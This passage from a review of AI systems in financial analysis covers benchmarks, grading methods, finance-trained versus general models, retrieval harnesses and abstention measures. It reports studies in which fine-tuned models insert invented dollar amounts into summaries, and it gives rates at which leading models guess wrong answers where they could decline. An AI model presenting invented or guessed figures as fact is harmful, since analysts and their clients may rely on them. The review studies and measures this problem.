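*DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, and that they also find evidence that matters to a decision without acting on it. This suggests that models now go wrong more in choosing the source, period and definition than in calculating. The paper covers long tasks in investment banking and private equity and does not count each kind of error. Most benchmarks record whether an answer is right but not which step caused the error, so it is hard to say which of the six errors are most common.

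### Outdated memory

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the documents. This happens when the search finds nothing useful, or when the harness does not make the model use what it found. The figure may once have been correct, like the 13.1% in the table.

Developers publish the date their training data ends, but it is a poor guide to what a model knows about finance. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures that knowledge directly with 9,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, half in Chinese and half in English, about facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Each of the 45 months has 200 questions, divided equally among economic policy, industry sectors, market trends, and the movements of individual assets. The model answers each question three times without access to documents, and the researchers plot its average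 accuracy by month.

If the model knows the older facts and lacks the newer ones, the plot falls from a high level to a low one. Li and colleagues first test whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. They then fit a curve with three parts: a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. If H is the high level, L the low level, S the last month of the high plateau and B the first month of the low one, the expected accuracy in a month m between S and B is

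H − (H − L) × (m − S) / (B − S).

Suppose a model scores 70% on facts up to January and 30% on facts from May onwards. The curve then gives 50% for March. The researchers call B the boundary of the model's knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so an accuracy of 30% means the model knows almost nothing about those later facts.

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the date depends on which questions are used. They called a boundary "tight" if the central 90% of the dates lay within six months. Both the dates and their precision differed between models. Three reviewers, two of whom had worked at major financial institutions, also checked a sample of 126 questions based on research reports, and a majority approved every one.

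Between S and B a model recalls some facts and misses others, so a few correct answers about recent months can give an analyst too much confidence in the rest. Recall can also distort tests of investment strategies on past data. Even if a researcher gives the model only documents from before a certain day, its training data may include what happened afterwards. Li and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, Sol and Luna, were significantly worse at recalling company earnings and ranking American assets beyond the measured dates, though the effects varied across markets and tasks.

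### How researchers score an answer

All benchmark scores depend on a reference answer, which a firm does not have when an analyst asks a new question. Researchers also have to decide how close an answer must come to the reference. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, only the answer of 15.0% in the table above passes. With a relative tolerance of 10%, anything from 13.5% to 16.5% passes, including the answer that used the wrong year's revenue. But too strict a tolerance fails correct answers that differ only in rounding. Asked how Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, one model answered that they fell by 78.72%. The reference was 79%, and Vals AI marked the answer correct.

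Many questions have several parts, and an answer may get only some of them right. Partial credit gives a share of the points for the correct parts, while all-pass scoring gives full marks if every part is right and zero otherwise. Vals AI combines partial credit with essential checks it calls "dealbreakers", which cover the facts or figures without which the answer is useless. An answer that misses one scores zero.

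Suppose the question about the invented company has three checks. The answer must give the margin as 15.0% (an essential check worth three points), define free cash flow (one point) and name the filing (one point). An answer that gives 15.0% and names the filing but doesn't define free cash flow earns four points out of five, or 80%, with partial credit and zero under all-pass. An answer of 15.8% scores zero under both, even with a perfect definition and citation, because it fails the essential check.

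People cannot read thousands of long answers for every new model, so language models do most of the grading. In version 1.1 of Finance Agent, one model grades each answer three times, and the most common verdict counts. In version 2, three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, form a panel. A panel evens out the errors of a single judge, but it does not help if the reference answer is wrong. The judges also come from companies whose newer models Vals AI ranks, which could bias the grading. Reassuringly, on another benchmark, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, replaced their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with a competitor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got nearly the same ranking.

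### Why small error rates add up

An answer that uses several figures is right only if all of them are. If a system gets each figure right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n figures right with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per figure, it would get all ten figures in an answer right about 90% of the time. Comparing the margins of five companies takes fifteen figures, which lowers this to 86%, and a memo with fifty figures would be free of errors 61% of the time. To get all ten figures right 99% of the time, the system would need to get each one right about 99.9% of the time.

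The question about Netflix is fairly simple. The model had to find figures for six months in two annual reports, add them into two quarterly totals and calculate the change.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. For example, a system that opens the wrong year's report gets every figure from it wrong. This clustering leaves more answers free of errors than the formula predicts, but the answers with errors contain more of them. For the same reason, a high score on single look-ups is weak evidence of how a system will perform on long pieces of work.

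### From FinQA to Finance Agent

Early datasets such as FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, used narrow questions. The system received an extract from a financial report, with a table and some text, and had to give a number or a phrase. Its answer was scored against a single correct one, and FinQA also scored the steps of the calculation. These datasets tested whether a system could combine a table with the text around it, but not whether it could find the right report.

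FinanceBench (Islam et al., 2023) came closer to an analyst's work by asking questions about the filings of listed companies. On a sample of 150 questions, GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time. Papers and vendors still quote this figure as if it were the error rate of general-purpose models, but it describes a model and a retrieval system from three years ago. It also combines refusals, which send the analyst back to the filing, with wrong answers, which may end up in a report.

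Models have improved a great deal since then. AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* scores them on 238 hard questions from FinanceReasoning, a test of complex financial reasoning. Qwen3-235B, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 62.61% correctly, and a later version that reasons at length before answering got 75.63%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max reached 88.24%. Progress on credit agreements has been slower. Vals AI stopped running CorpFin on new models in August 2026 because scores were no longer rising much, although the best model had reached only 73.19%. A few of the questions call for an opinion, such as whether a contract defines EBITDA in an unusual way, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

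Vals AI's Finance Agent tests whether an agent can both find and read the documents. Vals AI developed the 537 questions in version 1.1 with Stanford researchers, a large international bank and other experts. On 4 May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%, and models did best on simple retrieval.

Version 2 is harder, with 927 questions that require the depth of analysis Vals AI expects from a second- or third-year banker. Of these, 27 are public and 450 are available under licence. Vals AI bases its published scores only on the other 450, which it keeps private. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers behind the ranking.

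Every agent gets the same six tools: a search of the US regulator's filings database, a web search, a web page reader, a tool for querying the pages it has opened, a calculator and a source of share prices. It has two hours for each question, and a late answer scores zero. Vals AI runs every model three times and reports the average, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It also tightened the numerical tolerances. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51% on version 2, almost thirteen points less than on version 1.1, which had different questions and grading.

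In June 2026 the best score on version 2 was 57.86% with partial credit. No model reached 46% on all-pass, and scores for financial modelling and precedents were near 20%. By 19 August the leading model scored 60.60% with partial credit and 50.88% on all-pass, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide for buyers. About half of that model's answers therefore passed every check, and the other 9.72 points came from answers that had the essential facts right but missed something else. On 29 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, and the best all-pass score was 55.79%.

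The averages conceal large differences between the nine categories of question. These were the best scores in each on 29 October.

| Category | Leading model | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 84.8% |
| General qualitative analysis | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 83.4% |
| General quantitative analysis | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 79.7% |
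| Disclosure analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Gemini 4 Argon | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.5% |

The question about the invented company's margin would fall under general quantitative analysis, where the best model earns about four fifths of the credit. Comparables and precedents require the system to compare several companies or takeovers on the same basis. An agent might have to divide each company's value by its EBITDA and correct for obligations that appear only in a footnote. A single wrong convention makes the comparison wrong. In financial modelling, each calculated figure feeds the next, so errors compound. Vals AI describes a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, that took 34 turns to value a company and used 27 of them for successive calculator operations. Its results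 were close to the reference figures but outside the tolerance, and it failed most of the checks.

Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. As of 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Part of the rise since October comes from the change of test, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 58.59% to 67.85% and GPT-6 Astra's from 53.54% to 60.43%, but Gemini 4 Argon's by only about two points. Seven points separate first place from twentieth, and Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place, costs $0.18 per question, against $4.83 for the leader.

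Some of the points missing from a score of 69.47% come from answers that omitted a minor element, so the score does not mean that 30% of the answers are wrong. A bank may also see a different error rate on its own questions, which may be much easier or refer to documents that no public database holds. The leaderboards list only models, so they do not show how a junior analyst would have scored.

Sonwalkar's test, *DeepFinance*, moves further from question answering towards whole assignments. Its 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking take a professional 27.1 hours on average, and each comes with an average of 19 files and 84 grading criteria. The best of 22 configurations, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, met 57.6% of the criteria, though the data do not show which of the top four is best. The same model ranks only 31st on Finance Agent v2.1. This may be because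 Sonwalkar ran each model in its developer's own harness, while Vals AI uses one harness for all. The tasks also differ, and 21 is a small sample.

BigFinanceBench scores the weighted steps of a derivation separately from the final answer. AllMind reports that the leading system earned 67.1% on the steps and got 53.4% of the final answers right. An analyst who sees mostly correct steps therefore still has reason to check the final figure.

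### When the reference answer is open to dispute

Vals AI requires each question in version 2 to have a single correct answer with "no room for competing interpretations". One of its examples shows how difficult this is. The question asks whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which of the two years it was closer to owing one. American insurers owe a rebate if the share of premiums they spend on medical care, called the medical loss ratio, falls below a minimum, which is 80% for some kinds of plan and 85% for others.

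The model in the example divided Centene's medical costs by its premiums for the whole company and got 91.92% for 2025 and 86.22% for 2020. It concluded that Centene owed no rebate in either year and was closer to owing one in 2020. Vals AI gave the answer 100 points.

Adding service revenue to premiums in the denominator lowers the 2020 ratio to 83.11%, below the 85% minimum. The model considered this and rejected it because accounting rules and Centene's own definition exclude service revenue. That reason is sound, and a careful analyst would probably have made the same choice.

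The model's answer to the first part of the question is less secure. The law applies the minimum to individual plans, states and contracts, not to the company as a whole. In a note, the model reported that Centene had recorded liabilities under the minimum-ratio rules of $294 million at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020. The literal answer to the question is therefore "yes, on some plans, in both years". That answer is defensible, but it would score zero if "no" were an essential check. The comparison between the years also depends on the measure, because the liability was larger in dollars in 2025 but larger as a share of premiums in 2020 (0.24% against 0.17%).

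Asking for the whole company's ratio would remove this ambiguity, but rewording does not help where the answer depends on a forecast. Lu and colleagues studied 137 spreadsheets in which analysts forecast a company's accounts and derive a value for its shares, with two or three independent spreadsheets for each of 65 companies. They graded one analyst's spreadsheet using another's as the answer key. They compared up to nine quantities per pair, with tolerances of 5% for revenue forecasts and 10% for the value per share.

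The median score was 0.33, so a typical analyst agreed with a colleague on a third of the quantities. Of 108 pairs, 92.6% scored below 0.70. When the researchers made every tolerance four times as wide, a third of the pairs still scored below 0.70. Differences in the models' dates do not explain this result, because the median was the same for pairs that used data from the same financial year. None of the 14 such pairs with a value per share agreed on it within 10%.

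Analysts agreed most often on the risk-free rate, the return on safe government debt, which they can look up. They agreed on it in 66% of pairs, compared with 47% for next year's revenue and 13% for the weighted average cost of capital (WACC). WACC is the annual return that a company's lenders and shareholders require, and analysts use it to convert future cash flows into a value today.

The median difference in WACC between two analysts of the same company was 1.47 percentage points. A simple formula values a company by dividing next year's free cash flow by the WACC minus the expected long-term growth rate. Suppose the invented company again has a free cash flow of $930 million and grows by 2% a year. With a WACC of 8%, it is worth 930 / 0.06, or $15.5 billion. With a WACC of 9.47%, it is worth 930 / 0.0747, or about $12.4 billion, a fifth less. Competent analysts could defend either value,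 but a benchmark that used one as its reference would count the other as an error.

Lu and colleagues therefore grade in two ways. They use code to check items that have a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances and whether the historical figures match the source. For assumptions such as WACC, they accept values within a range they derived from 1,001 professional valuations. Serious structural faults cap the score. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years, so it could score no more than 40 out of 100.

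People also did the same tasks, which is rare among these benchmarks. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best of 24 agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, below all 12 senior analysts and 15 of the 18 juniors. Every agent did better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing the assumptions, with a median gap of 26 points, while the gap for senior analysts was 3.6.

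Grading against a range rewards assumptions for being usual. If most analysts are too optimistic about an industry, a system that shares their optimism gets full marks and a more accurate one may lose points. The method also still depends partly on a single analyst, because the accepted range for WACC starts from the value in one reference spreadsheet and the profit margin forecast has to come close to a figure from the same spreadsheet.

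## Finance-trained models, general models and the systems around them

General-purpose models hold the top places on Vals AI's leaderboard, yet Alam and colleagues write that finance-trained models do better. A leaderboard cannot show which kind is better, because its entries also differ in size, age and developer. Comparisons between systems that differ only in their training data, underlying model or harness are more useful.

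### Two ways to specialise a model

Developers can train a language model on financial text in the usual way, or fine-tune an already trained model on financial tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Nie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes three models called FinBERT. The 2019 version is BERT, a general model, trained further on financial text. The 2020 version was trained from scratch on financial communications alone, and the 2021 version was trained on a mix of financial and general text. A model trained on thousands of annual reports should be more likely to recognise "purchases of property, plant and equipment" as capital expenditure.

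Fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. The developer trains a finished model further on examples of a task, such as a thousand questions about profit margins with worked answers. In a common low-cost method, the developer leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains only a small set of additional ones. Nie and colleagues note that firms prefer fine-tuning where accuracy in one field, customisation or privacy matters most. Neither fine-tuning nor training from scratch replaces retrieval for documents newer than the training data.

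### BloombergGPT and its successors

The best-known model trained on financial text is BloombergGPT, the only evidence that Alam and colleagues cite for their claim. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a dataset of 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Most of the financial text came from websites. Company filings supplied about 14 billion tokens, fewer than the 23 billion of program code from GitHub.

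Training on financial text seems to have improved results on the tests of the time. On ConvFinQA, which asks linked questions about the figures in a financial report, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly. BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters, answered 36% correctly.

The advantage did not last long. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included J.P. Morgan employees, compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's general models and with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

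| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked questions about a report (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment of financial posts and news (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best model at question answering, though human experts scored higher, at 89.4. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and an older general model, GPT-NeoX, did as well as BloombergGPT at that task. The small models did best on the last two tasks, where the output has a fixed form and the developer has many labelled examples. Li, Chan and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, and they suspect that OpenAI's models did better because of their size. The comparison therefore shows that a strong general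 model can beat a finance-trained one, but it doesn't show that training on financial text is useless.

More recent studies compare more closely matched models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BizFinBench.v2*, tested 21 models on 28,860 questions from users of Chinese and American stock-market platforms. The best finance-trained model, Dianjin-R1, averaged 35.7%, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, averaged 41.3%. GPT-5 reached 61.5% and two financial experts 84.8%. Guo and colleagues blame the finance models' training data, which came from open datasets and covered too little of the business. The results by task also suggest that Dianjin-R1 was held back more by weak calculation and reasoning than by gaps in its knowledge of finance. It beat Qwen3-32B on four of the nine tasks, and nearly all of its overall deficit came from two, calculating financial indicators (25.3%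 against 48.4%) and reasoning about hypothetical events (22.0% against 47.2%).

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared finance models with the general model they were built from, testing how well each found 4,123 errors planted in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. Scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls if a model misses errors or raises false alarms. The general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 9.85. One finance version of it scored 15.81 and another 3.19, while Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger general model, scored 43.15. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on error detection improved its score by 10.7%. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 48.34, but it had also generated the planted errors, which may have helped it.

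Two other studies give weaker evidence on whether finance-trained or general models do better. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that general models did best on exam-style questions and finance models worst. However, four of its five finance models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and it counted the 32-billion-parameter Dianjin-R1 as a reasoning model rather than a finance model. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tests predictions of how share prices react to filings, finance models as a group had a small advantage for one period and no reliable advantage for the next. General Qwen models had the highest individual scores.

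### Fine-tuning that taught a model to invent figures

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) made two financial versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both versions then summarised the same 240 texts, of which 80 were excerpts from real 10-K filings and the rest were constructed. Half of the texts contained no amounts.

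Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Software can find an overt claim by looking for a currency next to a number, but it has to compare every number with the source to find a "covert-explicit" claim. A "covert-implicit" claim contains no number, so the checker has to understand the sentence. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim.

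| Level | Example | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The last row is unreliable because the software flagged the original model for correctly repeating phrases such as "remained stable". The paper's abstract gives 98% for the third model, but its detailed results support 90.8%. The clearest evidence comes from the 80 constructed texts that contained no amounts, so any amount in a summary must have been invented. The original model invented none, but both fine-tuned versions invented at least one in every summary.

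The fine-tuned models had learned what a financial summary usually contains and included it even when it was not in the source. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries by the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37%. One source text reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated this correctly, but the version trained on financial writing gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the text.

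The analyst with the free cash flow question would find this kind of error hard to notice. The model also trained on calculation exercises wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. If the analyst took that as the invented company's operating cash flow, the free cash flow margin would be (1,011 − 310) / 6,200, or 11.3%.

The calculation exercises improved arithmetic. A model that Li and Liu trained only on these exercises got 32% of 50 calculations right to within 1%, while the original model got none right. But every exercise required a number, so the model never learned when to leave one out. To check whether the amount of training was responsible for invented content, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It made overt inventions in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained on the same number of mixed examples. Li and Liu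 attribute the whole difference to the type of data. That probably overstates the effect, because the writing-only model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space and so had less opportunity to invent anything.

The experiment covers one small model, one task and one set of largely synthetic training examples, and Li and Liu acknowledge that larger models may invent less. The result is a reason for caution about a cheap and common way of specialising a model, but it does not show that all financial training has this effect. It also suggests that giving a badly tuned model the right figures is not enough to prevent invention. On constructed texts that contained amounts, the two fine-tuned models still made overt inventions in 58.8% and 95.0% of summaries.

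### What the harness adds

A harness can improve a model's answers without changing the model. It can help at four points in answering the question about the invented company's free cash flow margin.

1. Search. The harness queries a database of filings by company, form and year, which helps the model find the right report.
2. Reading tables. The harness keeps each table whole when it converts the filing into text, so the column headings and the "in millions" line stay with the figures.
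3. Calculation. The model passes the arithmetic to a calculator.
4. Cross-checks. The harness can look up the same figure in a second place, such as management's discussion of the results, and return any mismatch to the model.

Agents tend to search first, then read, then calculate. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) recorded the tool calls of four leading models. In the first tenth of each run, at least 80% of the calls were searches. The models then mostly read the pages they had found, and used the calculator near the end. Some models also tried to open web addresses from memory instead of searching for them. Claude Fable 5 did this for 26.7% of the addresses it tried, and these failed more often than addresses returned by a search.

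### Retrieval in detail: FinSAgent

Searching filings is hard because they are long and repeat much of the same legal language from company to company. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system that addresses two resulting problems. A model may search with words that the filing does not use, and the search may rank general passages on the right topic above the specific ones that contain the answer.

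The software indexes the filings in passages of about 200 words and writes summaries of longer sections in advance. It stores each table whole and writes a short description of it for the search to use. If the description matches a question, the model receives the full table.

Up to five agents work on each question in parallel. Four specialise in financial figures, the market, legal matters and the company's business, and each searches the corresponding parts of the 10-K. The fifth handles general questions. Each agent sees summaries of the sections that look most relevant before writing its search queries, so it can use the company's own names for its products and segments. The software searches by exact words, by meaning and through the section summaries, and combines the results.

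It then ranks the passages. One model scores each passage for relevance, and a second, smaller model estimates the risk that the passage is useless as evidence, using signals such as the page number and how many of the searches found it. The final score is

relevance × (1 − λ × risk),

where λ sets how heavily risk counts. Chi and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.30, in which the question was about the main risks facing the carmaker Zeekr. Suppose a standard paragraph on Chinese listing rules has a relevance of 0.90 and a risk of 0.95, and a paragraph on Zeekr's dependence on sales in China has a relevance of 0.85 and a risk of 0.76. The final scores are 0.90 × 0.715 = 0.64 and 0.85 × 0.772 = 0.66, so the specific paragraph moves ahead.

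Chi and colleagues measured recall, the percentage of relevant passages that the system finds, on five sets of questions. They held the number of passages passed to the model at about 35, so a version could not score higher simply by retrieving more.

| Version | Zeekr | Lotus | FinDER | FinanceBench | SECQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 28 | 41 | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| Several specialised agents | 31 | 35 | 57 | 71 | 74 |
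| Full system | 40 | 50 | 60 | 76 | 83 |

Adding agents alone lowered recall on the questions about Lotus, another car brand. On FinanceBench, an intermediate version that adapted its queries to the filings reached 80, four points more than the full system. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to chance and to competition for the 35 places. Even the full system missed most of the relevant passages for Zeekr.

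Better retrieval led to better answers. On SECQUE, a set of analysts' questions, FinSAgent scored 2.96 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 1.67 for basic retrieval with the same language model. In a blind review, finance-trained annotators rated 66% of FinSAgent's answers fully correct, compared with 52% and 40% for two rival systems.

The paper's claim that FinSAgent is best on all five sets is less secure, because it came first on only three when every system used the same model and led on the other two only after a change of model. The model that wrote the answers also graded them, so scores from different models are hard to compare. Better search will not correct some of the remaining errors, such as rounding mistakes and confusion between percentages and basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

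### FrontierFinance: the same models in different harnesses

Zhang and colleagues work at Samaya AI, which builds its own AI system for financial research. Their test has 220 questions, from the number of employees at US Steel to open-ended surveys of an industry. Former analysts and bankers wrote 11,543 criteria for the answers, about 52 per question. The same three models that judge version 2 of Finance Agent decide by majority vote whether an answer meets each criterion. A system's score is the share of criteria it meets on each question, averaged over all questions.

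Most of the general models ran in an adapted version of the harness from Vals AI's Finance Agent, with the same six tools but 300 seconds per question instead of two hours. Claude Fable 5 led this group with 49.2%. Kimi K3, an open model that anyone can run, reached 46.4% at $0.90 per question, against $4.06 for Fable 5. Open models may not be this close on every test. In *JFinBench* (2026), which is based on Japanese certification exams, they still trail the leaders on questions that depend on local tax, accounting and regulation.

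Three of the models also ran with nothing but their developer's own web search. The reasoning settings were the same in both conditions.

| Model | Web search only | Finance Agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The tools more than doubled GPT 5.5's score but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini made as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8, about 16 per question, but its answers were about half as long. Using the tools also raised the cost of a GPT 5.5 answer from $0.55 to $2.80.

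Samaya's own system came first overall, with 56.0%, but the company has an interest in the result and its staff designed the test. Samaya also kept about 4,300 more questions from the same pool, partly for internal development. The paper does not report that Samaya tuned its system on them, but a system developed on similar questions would have an advantage. Samaya's system cost $1.81 per question, against $4.06 for Fable 5, but these figures leave out the cost of storing and indexing data, which favours a company that relies on its own index. The questions and grading code are public, so others can at least rerun the general models.

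Zhang and colleagues' data show that both the model and the harness can substantially affect scores, but do not establish their conclusion that the harness matters more. Samaya's system combines its own models, tools and data, and nobody ran Claude Fable 5 inside it, so any of these could explain its 6.8-point lead. Within the Finance Agent harness, changing the model moved the score from 30.5% to 49.2%. Changing the harness around the same model moved the score by between −0.2 and +22.8 points.

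### Where the gains come from

The underlying model and the harness both have large effects on performance, and the effect of each depends on the other. Good tools helped GPT 5.5 far more than they helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Financial training has a smaller and less predictable effect. It gave BloombergGPT an advantage over the general models of its day, and it still helps with narrow tasks that have a fixed output and many labelled examples. On broader questions, newer general models have beaten finance-trained ones, and careless fine-tuning has made a model worse. The claim that general-purpose models fail where finance-specific models succeed does not hold for the models in these studies.

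Most of the finance models tested, however, are small and built on older general models. None of these studies uses the same harness to compare one of today's strongest models with a copy of it trained on financial data. A bank with good proprietary data might gain from training such a copy. If the bank has to choose, the evidence favours spending first on a strong general model and on search, table handling and checks.

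All of these comparisons concern accuracy or closely related qualities, such as completeness. About three quarters of the criteria in FrontierFinance check whether the answer contains a particular fact. Some exam questions in JFinBench and RealFin require knowledge of tax law or regulation, but a model can know a rule and still give an answer that breaks it. None of the studies tests whether a firm could lawfully send the answers to a customer. The researchers grade the quality of the reasoning as written and do not check whether it produced the result. Chi and colleagues suggest that their ranking method helps auditability because people can inspect its signals, but they did not ask anyone to reconstruct an answer from those signals.

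## Detecting errors, declining to answer and human review

Even the best agents still give wrong figures, so a firm has to find the errors before someone relies on them, or stop the system from answering when it should not. An error does much less harm when the system flags missing data. If it answers the question about the invented company with "about 20%, but I could not find the capital expenditure", the analyst can open the filing, find the $310 million and correct the margin to 15.0%. If it answers "20.0%" in the same tone as its correct answers, the analyst has no particular reason to check, and the figure may end up in research for clients.

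This difference in cost determines when a system should decline to answer. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss from using a wrong figure, and C the cost of having a person find the answer instead. The average loss from answering is p × L, so declining is better when p is greater than C / L. Measured in staff time, if finding the answer takes ten minutes and correcting a published error takes 40 hours, C / L is 10 / 2,400, or about 0.4%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time is not reliable enough to answer every question unchecked at that threshold. For a private working note, where an error might take an hour to correct, the threshold is 10 / 60, or 17%, and the same system could answer nearly everything.

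### Measures for a system that can decline

An accuracy score alone does not separate wrong answers from declined questions. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) therefore uses several measures together. For each of n questions, let e be 1 if the system gives a number and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if that number is correct and 0 otherwise.

- Coverage = (sum of e) / n
- Accuracy = (sum of c) / n
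- Selective accuracy = accuracy / coverage
- Silent-wrong rate = coverage − accuracy

If a system gives a number for 80 of 100 questions and 76 of the numbers are correct, its coverage is 80%, its accuracy 76%, its selective accuracy 95% and its silent-wrong rate 4%. Selective accuracy can rise without any improvement in the answers. If the system declined 20 of those 80 questions, including three of the four it got wrong, it would give 60 numbers with one error. Selective accuracy would rise to 98%, but accuracy over all questions would fall to 59%.

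Some questions have no valid single number, for instance because the text omits capital expenditure. For these, Ko and colleagues use the false numeric acceptance rate:

(questions without a valid number that get one anyway) / (all questions without a valid number)

As an exception, a number with a warning counts as correct handling when the ambiguity affects only how to read the number. This rate can be calculated without reference answers because any unqualified number is a mistake.

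### How often leading models guess

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that such scoring encourages models, and the developers who train them, to attempt every question. Its test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The questions cover six fields, including business and law.

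Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). In effect, this measures how often a model guesses when it does not know.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, guessed on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company's earlier article from late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at a high setting. Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

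A low guessing rate says nothing about how much a model knows. Third place, at 8%, goes to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer depends on both quantities:

(1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions would give about 18 wrong answers if it guessed incorrectly on 59% of the rest, and about one if it did so on 4%.

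Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when correct and wrong answers are equally common. If it is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or half-answers the other 9%. More than half of its failures would then be wrong answers. Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, all but three of the models in the test were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

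AA-Omniscience tests recall, so its guessing rate matters most to a financial system when the search finds nothing useful.

### Signals of a wrong answer inside the model

One way to spot a guess is to ask the same question again, since guesses tend to vary. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this method on about 6,100 FinQA questions. Three small open models each gave a main answer to a question, then up to eight further answers with some randomness in the choice of words. Wang called the main answer confident if all eight further answers agreed with it.

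| Model | Correct answers overall | Confident answers | Wrong answers among the confident ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | about 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 15% |

Agreement between repeated answers was a better sign of correctness for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's error rate fell from 40% overall to 15% among confident answers, while Qwen's fell only from 30% to 23%. Repetition does not expose a mistake when a model misreads a table the same way every time.

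Wang then compared cheaper signals that need no repetition. The first two use only the model's output.

- Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote the answer. They cost nothing extra.
- Self-assessment shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. It requires running the model once more.
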